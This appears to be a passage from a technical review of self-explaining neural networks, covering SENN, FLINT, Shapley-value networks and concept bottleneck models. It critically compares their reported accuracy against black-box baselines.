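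This freedom makes the explanation nearly worthless. If the concept scores are 2 and 1 and the class score is 4, the weights (2, 0) produce that score, but so do (0, 4) and (−10, 24). These three explanations differ on which concept mattered and even on the direction of its effect. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints, the model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no more interpretable.

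Their remedy is a stability penalty. If the weights were constants, the slope of the score with respect to the input would be θᵀJ, where J is the matrix of slopes of the concept scores. The penalty is the distance between this value and the actual slope:

L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖.

By the product rule, the difference inside the norm equals the sum of hi(x)·∇θi(x) over all concepts. The penalty therefore measures how much of the score's sensitivity to the input comes from changes in the weights. When the penalty is small, the weights act as coefficients of a linear model for inputs close to x. The full training loss is L_y + λ·L_θ + ξ·L_h, where L_y is the classification loss and L_h is the reconstruction loss.

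The penalty doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. In the two-feature example, a SENN could hold its weights constant at (1, −2) near the input (1, 0), at (−2, 1) near (0, 1) and at (−1, −1) near (1, 1). It would then classify all four inputs correctly, and the penalty would be zero at each because the weights change only in the space between them. Accuracy should drop mainly when inputs that need different weights lie close together.

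### What the SENN experiments measured

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola varied the strength of the penalty, λ, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Test accuracy was 99.11% with λ = 0 and 98.7% with λ = 1, the strongest setting, and the other settings fell in between. The 0.41-point drop means about 130 errors per 10,000 images instead of 89. The model whose explanations appear in the paper reached 99.03%.

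The version with λ = 0 still contains the concept encoder and the weighted sum, so the sweep measures the effect of the stability penalty but not of the rest of the explanation module. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare that version with an ordinary network only informally, noting that its 99.11% accuracy is slightly above typical results for LeNet, the small image network they based it on.

Their other results are harder to interpret. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal-recidivism risk scores, the SENN reached 82.02% accuracy, against 78.54% for logistic regression, which is also interpretable. On COMPAS and a breast-cancer dataset, they saw a trade-off between stability and accuracy as they varied λ, but the penalty often raised accuracy, probably because it reduced overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the SENN reached 78.56%. They judged this on par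 with regularised models of similar size but gave no baseline of their own, so the result can't be used to measure the accuracy gap.

### FLINT, an unrestricted predictor with an interpreter

In *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020) trained two models together, one to predict and one to explain. Their framework, FLINT, uses an ordinary network f to predict the class. An interpreter g takes the outputs of one or two of f's later hidden layers, turns them into a few dozen concept scores, and predicts the class from those scores with a linear layer. To explain a prediction, FLINT multiplies each concept score by its weight for the predicted class and lists the concepts with the largest products.

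The training loss has four parts:

L = L_pred + β·L_of + γ·L_if + δ·L_cd.

L_pred is the cross-entropy loss of f. L_of is a fidelity loss, the cross-entropy between the class probabilities of g and those of f, which pushes the two towards the same prediction. L_if is a reconstruction loss like SENN's. L_cd makes explanations concise and varied using entropy, which is low when one concept dominates and high when all are equally active. It lowers the entropy of each image's concept scores, so that few concepts explain the image, and raises the entropy of the average scores over a batch, so that different images use different concepts. A further term keeps the scores small.

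Parekh and colleagues found that training with all the losses from the start often went badly. They therefore use only the prediction and reconstruction losses for the first two passes through the data, then add the fidelity loss in the third and the conciseness loss in the fourth. The exact timing mattered little on CIFAR-10 unless the fidelity loss was added very late.

Because g uses f's hidden layers, the interpreter's losses also change f, which could make f less accurate than a network trained alone. The table shows almost no such loss of accuracy. FashionMNIST contains small images of clothing, and QuickDraw contains sketches, here from ten classes of animals, fruit and vegetables. All figures are averages over four runs.

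| Dataset | Plain network (%) | SENN (%) | FLINT's f (%) | FLINT's g (%) | g agrees with f (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.4 | 84.2 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7 | 77.8 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 93.2 |
| QuickDraw | 85.3 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 90.8 |

The SENN column provides the comparison missing from the original SENN paper, though the comparison is imperfect. On CIFAR-10 and QuickDraw, Parekh and colleagues built the SENN on a VGG-style network and the plain classifier on ResNet18, so the 6.9-point gap on CIFAR-10 partly reflects the different backbones. The 6.2-point gap on FashionMNIST is better evidence of how much accuracy SENN loses, since both networks use LeNet-style architectures, but the SENN ran with its default settings and might have done better with tuning.

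### Disagreement between the predictor and the interpreter

FLINT's f is at most 0.2 points less accurate than the plain network, but g produces the explanation. On FashionMNIST, f and g choose different classes for 8.5% of the test images. For those images, the concepts behind g's answer support a class that f did not predict. A builder could avoid this mismatch by using g to make the predictions, as Parekh and colleagues suggest when faithfulness is the main aim. Accuracy would then be below the plain network's by 3.6 points on FashionMNIST, 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on MNIST, with no loss on QuickDraw.

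f and g can have similar accuracies and still disagree often. On CIFAR-10, they disagree on 6.8% of images, but their accuracies differ by only half a point because the number of images that only f gets right is close to the number that only g gets right. A paper that reports both accuracies but not the agreement rate therefore leaves out the figure a user most needs.

Parekh and colleagues argue that some disagreements are tolerable, because g's concepts may still help to explain f's class if that class is among g's top choices. On QuickDraw, f's class was among g's top three for 96.9% of images. It was correct but outside g's top three for only 0.7%. They also propose using disagreement as a warning sign. Among the drawings of apples, f was right and g wrong on only three, and all three looked nothing like apples.

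Agreement between the interpreter g and the classifier f depends heavily on how many concepts g may use. On QuickDraw, they agreed on 90.8% of images with 24 concepts, 57.6% with eight, and 19.5% with four. On MNIST, four concepts were enough for 87.4% agreement. Shorter explanations are easier to read, but here they reduce agreement, and f's accuracy may not reflect the drop.

Agreement between g and f also depends on which hidden layer g uses. On QuickDraw, it rose from 78.0% with the ninth convolutional layer to 96.0% with the sixteenth. However, layers very close to the output have already separated the classes, so an interpreter that uses them can learn one concept per class. Such an interpreter agrees with f almost perfectly, but an explanation such as "dog, because the dog concept is active" does not explain the prediction. Parekh and colleagues avoided the last block of ResNet18 in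 their main experiments for this reason.

With more classes, g disagreed with f more often, though f remained about as accurate as the plain network. In single runs, f reached 70.8% against the plain network's 70.7% on CIFAR-100, and 71.0% against 71.3% on the bird dataset CUB-200. g agreed with f on only 85.2% and 80.0% of the images, respectively.

Even when f and g predict the same class, their final layers differ, so f may have relied on information that g ignores. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the shared hidden layers don't guarantee complete faithfulness. SENN has only one predictor, but its weights can determine the class regardless of the concept scores. Parekh and colleagues tested this by shuffling each image's concept scores, so that the score for one concept got the weight meant for another. SENN's accuracy fell by only 0.5 points on MNIST and 0.3 on QuickDraw, while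 g's fell by 87.6 and 74.9 points. SENN's small drop makes sense if θ, which has access to the whole image, gives the correct class large weights on every concept, because any order of concept scores then leads to the same class. SENN lost more on FashionMNIST (10.9 points) and CIFAR-10 (17.5 points), so the concepts mattered somewhat there.

FLINT also trained much faster than SENN, taking about 26 minutes on CIFAR-10 compared with 170 on the same hardware. SENN's stability penalty includes a gradient, so training has to compute second derivatives.

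### A separate linear classifier for every input

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, applied the idea of input-dependent weights directly to the columns of a table. They use a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another model. For each row x, it produces a complete linear classifier with one weight per column and class, plus an offset per class:

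z_c(x) = w_c,1(x)·x1 + … + w_c,M(x)·xM + w_c,0(x).

The scores z_c then become class probabilities in the usual way. A column's contribution to a prediction is its weight times its value. One pass through the hypernetwork yields both the prediction and the explanation. In SENN's terms, the columns are the concepts and the hypernetwork is θ.

Instead of SENN's stability penalty, Kadra and colleagues add the sum of the absolute values of the generated weights to the loss, which favours explanations with few large weights. They argue that the network learns similar classifiers for similar rows even without that penalty, and tested this on a toy problem with two interlocking half-moons of points. The network as a whole classified every point correctly. The linear classifier generated to explain a single point was right for 84% of its neighbours when they took the ten nearest from each class,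 and for 77% of the nearest 200.

The offset is a possible weakness because it also varies with the input. A hypernetwork could set every column weight to zero and put the whole score in the offset, which would match the accuracy of any network while attributing nothing to any column. The penalty on weights doesn't rule this out, even though, as written, it covers the offset too. The smallest weights that reach a given score put everything on the column with the largest absolute value, or on the offset if no column's absolute value exceeds 1. Anyone using such a model should check what share of the score comes from the offset.

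Kadra and colleagues measured accuracy on 35 classification datasets with between 690 and 539,383 rows. Their comparison included logistic regression, decision trees, two strong tree ensembles (random forests and CatBoost) and two neural networks with built-in explanations. They tuned each method for up to 100 trials or one day. They conclude that their networks retain the accuracy of black-box deep networks, perform comparably to the best tabular classifiers and outperform earlier explainable designs. Their training procedure also combines several saved versions of the network, which can raise accuracy even without an explanation module, so a neural baseline should use the same technique.

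They compare methods with a test based on each method's rank on each dataset. Ranks show which method was better but not by how much, so two methods with similar average ranks can still differ by several points on the dataset a builder cares about.

### Predictions as sums of Shapley values

SENN and the per-input linear classifiers leave some freedom in how a network divides a score among concepts or columns. Shapley values, which come from game theory, fix the division. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it raises the classifier's score when all features start out masked and are added one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

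For example, suppose the score is 0 with no features, 2 with feature A alone, 1 with B alone and 5 with both. Adding A raises the score by 2 if A comes first and by 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. Adding B raises the score by 1 or 3, so its value is 2. The two values add up to the full score of 5, and A and B split equally the extra 2 points that arise only when both are present.

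Exact Shapley values require the classifier's score on every subset of features, and their number doubles with each added feature. Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, trained a network called ViaSHAP to output the values directly and to use their sum as its prediction. For each training example, they mask a random subset of the features and compare the network's score on the remaining set S with the sum of the values it assigned to those features when it received the full input. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus β times the average of

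(v(S) − v(∅) − sum of φi over the features i in S)²,

where φi is the network's Shapley value for feature i. If v stays fixed, the true Shapley values minimise this average under the right choice of sampling probabilities.

But v changes during training, because the same network computes both v and φ. In the example with A and B, the true values are 3 and 2 while the scores for each feature alone are 2 and 1, so the squared error is 1 for each. Training can reduce this error only by changing how the classifier behaves. If the error were zero for every input and subset, each φi would depend on feature i alone, and the classifier would be additive. The Shapley loss therefore conflicts with the prediction loss whenever features interact, and a large enough β should reduce accuracy.

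The ablation by Alkhatib and colleagues fits this analysis. Predictive performance hardly depended on β over a wide range, and the explanations came closer to the true Shapley values as β grew. Raising β around 200-fold or more hurt performance, and at substantially larger values the network failed to learn properly.

The ViaSHAP paper tests four versions of the method on 25 tabular datasets, measuring AUROC with default settings for all methods. The best version used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. It had the best average rank, though its difference from XGBoost and random forests wasn't statistically significant. It also did significantly better than an identical KAN trained without the Shapley loss, the comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of the explanation. Masking random features during training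 may explain this gain by reducing overfitting, which is particularly likely in an untuned baseline.

The results for individual datasets vary more than the ranks suggest.

| Dataset | ViaSHAP with KAN (AUROC) | XGBoost (AUROC) | Similarity to true Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.930 | 0.973 | 0.970 |
| Theorem proving | 0.822 | 0.858 | 0.725 |
| Higgs | 0.801 | 0.799 | 0.917 |
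| PC2 | 0.827 | 0.646 | 0.534 |

The last column gives the cosine similarity between the network's explanations and accurately computed Shapley values, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. ViaSHAP's largest advantage over XGBoost was on PC2, where its explanations were among its least accurate. A variant with a different type of curve had an AUROC of 0.818 there, only 0.009 lower, and its explanations were much more accurate, with a similarity of 0.905.

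Versions built on ordinary multilayer networks ranked below every competitor. On the dataset Jannis, one of them scored 0.571, barely above chance, while the KAN version reached 0.864. The seven-model comparison includes no plain multilayer network, so it doesn't show whether the Shapley loss or the network caused the poor results. The KAN result may not carry over to other backbones.

*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the ViaSHAP loss in ShapPFN, a transformer that takes both the labelled rows of a table and the rows to classify as input. Standard ViaSHAP requires the score to be zero when all features are masked. ShapPFN removes this limit by adding a base term to the feature contributions. Alkhatib and colleagues also describe a relaxed version of ViaSHAP with such a term.

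### Shapley values for image classifiers

Fan, Yang and Ma (2025) extended the approach to large image networks in *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization*, presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026. They divide a photograph into 196 patches. The network gives every patch a score for each class, and the class score is the sum over patches. During training, a second branch with the same weights processes the image with some patches missing, and a Shapley loss compares its total with the sum of the original scores for the remaining patches. The explanation is a map of how much each patch contributed to the predicted class.

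They started from networks already trained on ImageNet, replaced the final stage and continued training on the same dataset. ViT-B is a vision transformer. The last two columns give arithmetic operations per image, in billions.

| Backbone | Plain network (%) | Shapley version (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Operations, plain | Operations, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 75.0 | 76.8 | −1.8 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
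| ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 76.3 | −1.0 | 4.1 | 6.6 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the Shapley loss improves classification. The table doesn't establish this, because the Shapley versions had additional training and the plain pretrained networks did not. The ResNet version also uses a finer grid of features, which increases its computation by about 60%. A fairer baseline would have the same grid, the same number of further training steps and a weight of zero on the Shapley loss. The plain ResNet-50 also scores lower than the one Oikarinen and colleagues used as their dense baseline. Compared with that network, the gain would be only about 0.2 points.

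The results are still evidence against a large loss of accuracy. In the same comparison, HarsanyiNet, an earlier design that obtains Shapley values through a specialised architecture, reached 67.1%, and BagNet, which extracts features from separate patches, reached 63.5%. A Shapley loss of zero would force a classifier to score each patch independently, so BagNet's result gives a rough idea of how much accuracy could fall if that loss were weighted too heavily. At the weight Fan and colleagues chose, the network evidently kept most of the useful interactions between patches.

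They also adapted a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and compared how often its first choice was correct before and after the change. Accuracy stayed nearly the same, without the gain seen on ImageNet. When the model chose an image for a caption, accuracy fell from 42.2% to 42.1% on the MS COCO dataset and from 71.2% to 70.8% on Flickr30k. When it chose a caption for an image, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 58.9% on MS COCO and fell from 85.7% to 85.5% on Flickr30k.

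The explanations did well on faithfulness tests, which delete the pixels an explanation ranks as most important and measure the drop in the classifier's confidence. The average drop was 0.803 for the Shapley ViT-B, against 0.755 for the best post-hoc method on the plain ViT-B. However, these are different classifiers, and only the Shapley version had Shapley training on images with missing patches. Part of the difference may therefore come from how each network reacts to deleted pixels, rather than from how well the explanations rank them.

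All of these methods require training a network to explain its own predictions. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) transfers this ability from a vision transformer that already has it to one trained only for prediction. It uses task arithmetic, which adds differences between trained networks' weights to the weights of another network. Changing the receiving network's weights may also change its predictions, so the builder has to measure its accuracy before and after the transfer.

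## Concept bottlenecks

Unlike SENN and FLINT, a concept bottleneck uses concepts that people have named before training, such as "red wing" or "bone spur". Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Older systems for recognising faces and animals had used it until end-to-end networks became more accurate. To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer to have one unit per concept and add a loss that pulls each unit towards its concept's label, which is needed only during training. The first part of the network, g, then computes concept scores from the image, and the second part, f, predicts the class from those scores alone.

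### Independent, sequential and joint training

Each training example consists of an image x, its concept labels c and its class y. Let L_Y be the class loss and L_C the sum of the losses for the individual concepts. Independent training fits the two parts separately, with sums over the training examples:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y).

Here f learns from the true concept labels, but at test time it receives the predictions of g, which contain mistakes. Sequential training fits g in the same way, keeps it fixed and then fits f to its output, so f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y). This allows f to give less weight to concepts that g often gets wrong. Joint training fits both parts at once and minimises

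Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c)].

Joint training becomes ordinary training without concepts as λ approaches zero, and it approaches sequential training as λ grows very large. It lets the class loss adjust the concept scores, which should help accuracy but may pull the scores away from their labels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes that results depend heavily on λ. Koh and colleagues chose the λ with the highest task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high.

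### The original results on knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was grading the severity of osteoarthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed for each X-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The second was identifying the species in CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, using 112 yes/no concepts such as wing colour. The crowd workers' concept labels for the birds were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced each label with the majority value for that concept within the species.

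The arthritis grade was treated as a number from 0 to 3, so the X-ray column gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the typical size of a mistake in grades. The standard network has the same layers but no concept loss. The multitask network learns to predict the concepts as a side task, but its class prediction doesn't depend on them.

| Network | X-rays (RMSE) | Birds (% wrong) | Gap to standard on birds (points) | Gap to multitask on birds (points) |
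|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5 | | |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 16.2 | | |

Koh and colleagues describe the bottlenecks as comparable to the standard network. That is fair for the X-rays, but all three lose accuracy on birds, by more than the variation between training runs. The multitask network is a better baseline for the effect of the bottleneck itself because, unlike the standard network, it was trained on concept labels. With that baseline, the advantage on X-rays shrinks from 0.023 to 0.007, which is within the variation between runs, and the gap on birds grows by 1.3 points.

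On birds, independent and sequential training both give a concept error rate of 3.4%, or about four mistakes per photograph across 112 concepts. If these mistakes were statistically independent, only about 2% of photographs would have every concept right. The final layer still finds the correct species for 76% of photographs, because most species differ in many concepts.

Koh and colleagues also sketch why a bottleneck can beat a standard network. They assume that the concepts are noisy linear functions of d input features, that the target is a noisy linear function of k concepts, and that there is a lot of training data. An independent bottleneck's excess error, divided by that of an ordinary linear regression, is then at most

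((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise variances of the target and the concepts. With a tenth as many concepts as features, and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the target, the ratio is at most 0.18. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, the limit rises to 0.55. The X-ray results fit this picture, since the sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On birds, the standard and joint networks were more accurate than the other two bottlenecks at every amount of data.

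Which model is more accurate can also depend on the test images. In one experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto their own type of background, such as a forest path, and then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the joint bottleneck got 48.2% wrong. Many species share each concept, so during training a concept appears against many backgrounds and is less closely tied to any one of them. The test was artificial, and Koh and colleagues don't expect every concept set to have this effect.

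### Correcting concepts by hand

In a concept bottleneck, a user who notices a wrong concept score can replace it, and f then recomputes the class. The baseline doesn't allow this. Even in the multitask network, editing a predicted concept doesn't change the class, because the network doesn't use that concept to predict the class.

Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections on the X-rays by replacing predicted concepts with the radiologists' values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3, compared with 0.441 for the standard network. With a person's help, a bottleneck may therefore outperform a standard network that would otherwise be more accurate. The comparison doesn't count the person's time, though, and someone who can grade the X-ray directly has little need to correct its concepts. Corrections make more sense when the concepts are easier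 to recognise than the class, as with wing colour and bird species.

The training scheme that is most accurate without corrections may gain the least from them. On X-rays, the independent bottleneck was the least accurate of the three without corrections and the most accurate once all ten concepts were corrected. Its final part had learned from true concept labels, which the corrections supply. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint bottleneck on X-rays with λ at only 0.01, correcting its concepts slightly increased the error.

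Corrections are also harder to enter when f takes raw scores, because no fixed score means "yes". On the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues corrected a score by replacing it with a very high or very low value from the training data. Giving f probabilities instead made corrections work better, but raised the joint bottleneck's error without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to reduce the number of corrections a user has to make. Before training, they rank the concepts one at a time, each time adding the concept cᵢ with the highest value of

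I(cᵢ; y) − average of I(cᵢ; cⱼ) over the concepts cⱼ already chosen.

The first term measures how much information the concept gives about the class, and the second measures how much it repeats earlier concepts. Once "red breast" is on the list, "red throat" may add little, so a concept about the bill could come next. The network has several final layers, one for the first 8 concepts, one for the first 16 and so on, and the training loss is the sum of their class losses.

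On CUB, the accuracy of this model rose from 73.2% with no corrections to 88.7% after 16 and 98.5% after 32. These figures are probably optimistic. The 112 concepts in the Matryoshka experiments suggest that they used the labels from Koh and colleagues' version of CUB. In that version, the "true" value of a concept is the species' majority value, so each correction gives the model information about the species that a user may not be able to see in the photograph.

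The result on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, raises a further doubt. The task is to predict whether annotators labelled a face "attractive", and accuracy rose from about 80% to almost 100% after three corrections. CelebA labels 40 attributes, so removing the target should leave 39 concepts, but Chen and colleagues count 40. If the target is still among them, correcting it gives the model the answer.

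### Concepts without hand-made labels

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so later designs take them from existing models. The post-hoc concept bottleneck, designed by Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, starts with a trained network and keeps its weights fixed. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* describes training a concept predictor and a class predictor on the output of the network's last hidden layer. The concept labels can come from another dataset or from text descriptions. Although the design is called "post-hoc", the explanation is built in, because the new class prediction comes from the concept scores. However, these models usually need a side channel from the features to the class to reach competitive accuracy.

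Oikarinen and colleagues introduced label-free concept bottlenecks, which take both the concepts and their labels from pretrained models. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) summarises the steps. A language model lists visual features for each class, such as "a long orange bill", and CLIP scores how well each image matches each phrase. The builder trains a linear layer to turn the backbone's features into concept scores resembling CLIP's, then trains a sparse linear layer to predict the class from those scores. The backbone can be any image network, because CLIP is only needed to produce the training scores.

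LaBo, by Yang and colleagues, also gets candidate concepts from a language model, but then selects a smaller set with submodular optimisation, which suits goals with diminishing returns, where a phrase adds less if a similar one is already in the set. LaBo uses CLIP as its backbone and takes each concept score directly from it. The score is the similarity between two lists of numbers, one computed from the image and one from the phrase, so it requires no training on concept labels.

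These scores can be poor measures of the concepts they are named after. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) compared CLIP's scores for 312 bird attributes with human labels for individual photographs. The larger of two CLIP versions had an AUROC of 0.565, where 0.5 is chance. A linear layer trained on the same image features with the human labels reached 0.859.

Srivastava and colleagues designed VLG-CBM to make the labels more accurate. A language model again proposes concepts for each class, but Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a text description, then looks for each concept in the image. The builder discards detections below a confidence threshold and removes any concept that was never found, which eliminates non-visual phrases such as "loud music". The remaining detections become yes/no labels for training the concept layer. The builder also uses crops around the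 detected areas as extra training images, then freezes the concept layer and trains a sparse final layer on its scores.

These labels may contain class information, because the detector checks each image only for the concepts listed for its class. If "curved claws" is listed for only one species, photographs of other birds with curved claws get the label "absent" for that concept. Training on these labels can then lead the concept layer to recognize the species rather than its claws.

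### Recent results with a black-box baseline

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* compares several concept bottlenecks with a black box on CUB, AwA2 (photographs of animals) and aPY (photographs of animals and everyday objects). It also tests a penalty on I(X;C), the information that the concept scores carry about the image. For each concept, the network predicts a mean and a spread and draws the score at random from the distribution they define, so a wide spread hides detail. The loss is the class cross-entropy plus the concept cross-entropy plus β · I(X;C). Accuracy was almost the same for values of β between 0.1 and 0.9.

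The penalised rows below use the version that estimates I(X;C) explicitly. This version was initially more accurate than the cross-entropy version because the cross-entropy version's training was unstable. When the researchers blocked one gradient from reaching the image encoder, the cross-entropy version's accuracy on CUB rose from 60.8% to 72.6%, and the gap disappeared.

| Model | CUB (%) | AwA2 (%) | aPY (%) |
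|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 91.9 | 89.3 | 86.6 |
| Independent bottleneck | 63.9 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| Joint bottleneck | 70.8 | 87.6 | 79.7 |
| Joint bottleneck with penalty | 72.6 | 87.4 | 86.0 |
| AR-CBM | 76.1 | 88.4 | 87.3 |
| AR-CBM with penalty | 77.4 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| IntCEM | 75.9 | 88.4 | 86.9 |
| IntCEM with penalty | 77.3 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

AR-CBM predicts the concepts one after another, so that each can depend on the earlier ones. IntCEM represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. On CUB, even the best model in the table is 14.5 points below the black box. On AwA2, most of the gaps are below two points. On aPY, AR-CBM and IntCEM beat the black box even without the penalty, so the penalty can't explain their lead.

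Part of the accuracy gap on CUB comes from short training. The joint bottleneck reached 70.8% after 100 passes through the data and 79.5% after 1,000, which is higher than AR-CBM after 200 passes and IntCEM after 300. Adding the penalty raised the 1,000-pass result to 81.0%. With 1,000 passes, the gap to the same black box falls from 21.1 points to 12.4, or to 10.9 with the penalty. The newer designs' lead over the joint bottleneck in the table may therefore be due to longer training.

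The longer training barely improved concept accuracy, which went from 95.6% to 95.7%, while class accuracy rose by 8.7 points. The researchers suggest that the network may be overfitting to the class. The final layer may also have learned to use the same concepts better, or leakage may have increased. Concept accuracy isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because it only measures whether each score is on the correct side of the threshold.

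### Why CUB scores from different papers don't subtract

The Matryoshka paper's table of CUB results lists only concept bottlenecks. On the official train/test split, a sequential bottleneck scored 69.87%, an "independent" one 70.38%, a label-free one 74.06% and the Matryoshka model 73.20%. Chen and colleagues describe their independent baseline as a model trained separately for each number of concepts, so it may differ from Koh and colleagues' scheme of the same name.

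Comparing a bottleneck with a black box from another paper can misstate the accuracy gap. The sequential bottleneck, at 69.9%, would be 22.0 points below the black box in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (91.9%) and 12.6 points below Koh and colleagues' standard network (82.5%). When Koh and colleagues trained both a standard network and a sequential bottleneck, the gap was 6.8 points.

The studies differ in more than their baselines.

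| Study | Concept labels | Image network | Plain concept bottlenecks (%) | Black box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | 112, the same for all birds of a species | Inception-v3, trained further on CUB | 75.7 to 80.1 | 82.5 |
| *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* | 112 | Inception, 100 passes | 63.9 to 70.8 | 91.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | 112 | Inception-v3, trained further on CUB | 69.9 to 70.4 | |
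| Panousis and Marcos | 312, separate for each photograph | CLIP, fixed | 15.4 to 81.3 | |

Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the papers divide the images the same way. Koh and colleagues also used the official test images, but their sequential bottleneck scored 5.8 points higher than the one in the Matryoshka paper. One possible reason is that they set aside a fifth of the training images to choose settings, then retrained on all the training images. The two black boxes in the table also differ by 9.4 points, almost four times the gap that Koh and colleagues found for joint training.

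The choice of labels changes the task. When all birds of a species share the same concept values, those values can identify the species even if the bird in the photograph has an unusual colour. Labels for individual photographs describe what the annotators saw, so two birds of the same species can have different values. Another cause of the wide range for Panousis and Marcos is that their classifier discards concepts whose scores are below a threshold. Raising this threshold from 0.001 to 0.9 reduced the accuracy from 81.3% to 15.4%.

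### What short explanations cost

An explanation with 300 concepts is hard to read, but using fewer concepts usually reduces accuracy. Long lists also have a less obvious problem, which Srivastava and colleagues demonstrate with a theorem. Suppose that a backbone produces d features and that the concept layer computes k random weighted sums of them, without any training. A linear final layer can use these sums to approximate any linear classifier that works on the features directly. If the classifier has weights w, the expected squared error of its score is at most

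v · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² for k below d, and zero for k of d or more,

where v is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, 512 random "concepts" are enough to reproduce a linear probe exactly, whatever names the builder gives them. A large linear concept layer that matches its probe is therefore no evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

Srivastava and colleagues compare models at a fixed number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for a class. At an NEC of five, VLG-CBM beat earlier concept bottlenecks by 4.27 to 51.09 points across five datasets. When results were averaged over several NEC values, its lead ranged from 0.45 to 29.78 points. Concept models that differ greatly when explanations are short can thus perform almost equally when explanations are longer. These margins are between concept models, so they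 don't measure the gap to a black box.

Chen and colleagues use a stricter count, the total number of concepts in the bottleneck. A model with an NEC of five can use a different set of five concepts for each species, whereas a bottleneck of eight must separate all 200 species with the same eight. LAD is a large set of images with labelled attributes.

| Concepts in the bottleneck | CUB (%) | LAD (%) | CelebA (%) |
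|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.94 | 7.76 | 79.40 |
| 16 | 63.24 | 14.64 | 79.50 |
| 32 | 71.80 | 35.40 | 79.52 |
| 64 | 73.21 | 67.34 | |
| All (112, 256 and 40) | 73.20 | 97.89 | 79.58 |

On CUB, the model can drop 80 of its 112 concepts and lose only 1.4 points of accuracy. On LAD, keeping only 32 concepts lowers accuracy by more than 60 points. On the CelebA task, which has only two classes, eight concepts give nearly the same accuracy as 40. How short an explanation can be depends on the task, so a builder has to measure accuracy across the full range of concept counts.

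Choosing the right concepts matters most when there are few. With eight concepts on CUB, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 34% with the ranked order and 3% with a random one. With all 112, the order made no difference. Accuracy also depends on training. With 16 concepts, it rose from 63.24% to 72.09% when Chen and colleagues kept the class loss from changing the concept scores. Missing information in the concepts therefore explains less than half of the drop at 16 concepts in the table.

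Panousis and Marcos counted the concepts that contributed to the prediction for a single photograph. In their simplest test on CUB, the classifier kept only the highest-scoring of the 312 attributes. They also measured precision, the share of kept concepts that people had marked as present in the photograph.

| Concepts kept | Accuracy, trained scores (%) | Precision, trained scores | Accuracy, CLIP scores (%) | Precision, CLIP scores |
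|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.60 | 0.80 | 21.65 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 34.12 | 0.75 | 28.20 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 47.82 | 0.68 | 34.20 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 60.72 | 0.55 | 43.16 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 70.80 | 0.38 | 50.62 | 0.14 |

With trained scores, a bottleneck that kept about 298 concepts reached 81.1% accuracy, so cutting the list to 16 lowers accuracy by 33 points. Part of the decline in precision is unavoidable, because the bird photographs shown in the paper have only 28 to 34 marked attributes, so no more than about half of a list of 64 concepts can be correct.

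Learning which concepts to keep recovers most of the accuracy. Panousis and Marcos trained a second set of weights that switches each concept on or off for each photograph. With trained scores, the model reached 77.5% accuracy using about 11 concepts per photograph, at a precision of 0.54. With CLIP scores, it reached 76.4% using about 14, at a precision of 0.18.

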